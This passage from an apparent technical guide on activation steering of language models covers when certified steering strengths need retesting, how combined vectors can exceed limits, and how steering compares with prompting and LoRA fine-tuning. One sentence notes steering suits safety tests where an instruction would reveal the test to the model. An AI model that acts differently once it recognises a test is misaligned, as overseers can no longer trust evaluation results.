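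| Limit of 1.6 in the example | Failure rate | Prompts like the test set | None | Sampled, with stated confidence | Upper bound on failures |

### When to retest

A certified strength applies only to the exact system the operator tested. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the new version after any update and calibrating it again on fresh data before deployment. Reusing the old prompts until some strength passes would undermine the guarantee, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

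A new model version is the clearest reason to retest. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved vectors trained for mathematical reasoning between versions of the same model. With vectors from its base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 94% of the usual gain, but the instruction-tuned 7B model kept 55%. The 7B model did worse with vectors from the mathematics version than with no steering.

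Changing the layer also calls for a new test, even after converting the strength to the new layer's scale. Raj added vectors at several depths, each with 20% of the average activation's length. The average effect on other behaviours was two to six times larger at about 42% of the model's depth than at the other depths tested. Changes to the prompt template matter too. *FaithSteer-BENCH* reports that changing the template or the model's assigned role affected some steering methods much more than others.

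Adding a second steering vector can exceed the limit even if each vector is within its own. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic tone. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity, each at a strength of 1.6, push the activation by 1.6 × 1.46 = 2.3 along each direction, close to the 2.4 at which the model fails in the worked example. For concise and expert tone, the similarity was −0.45, so each vector would cancel almost half of the other.

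One method for combining vectors in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) removes from the second vector the part it shares with the first, but later layers can still mix the two vectors' effects. To decide which behaviours to retest first, an operator could use the approach in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which ranks likely side effects among 67 behaviours before any steering.

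### When the margin is too small

If steering no longer has a useful effect at the certified strength, a prompt or fine-tuning may work better. Yang and colleagues compared all three on Gemma-2-2B. LoRA, the fine-tuning method in this table, trains a small set of additional weights, and A-PSR is a learned steering method that adjusts its strength to each token. The first three columns of results are changes on scales from 0 to 2:

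| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Overall improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The prompt had three times the effect of the difference-in-means vector and reduced relevance less than half as much. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that prompting was stronger and more stable than steering overall. Steering could match prompting for broad targets but did worse than prompting as the targets became more specific.

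*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced the family of methods that includes A-PSR. It reports that these methods compare favourably with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that scores outputs on the target concept, relevance and fluency. It also finds that prompting is better for complex instructions. Yang and colleagues confirm that A-PSR compares favourably with prompting, but find that it has more side effects.

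The case for fine-tuning has less evidence behind it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that few studies compare fine-tuning directly with steering. The practical advantage of fine-tuning is that the operator tests one fixed model, with no steering strength that someone might later raise. However, the fine-tuned model needs the same fragility tests, and reversing the change means switching models.

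Steering may still be the right choice for removing toxicity, where it outperformed prompting in Macocco and colleagues' comparison, or for safety tests in which an instruction would reveal the test. An operator can also combine a prompt with weaker steering. In the example, if an added instruction let the operator reduce the strength from 2 to 1 and the model still first failed at 2.4, the margin under perturbation would rise from 1.2 to 2.4. The operator would have to measure that failure point again, because the instruction changes the prompt template.
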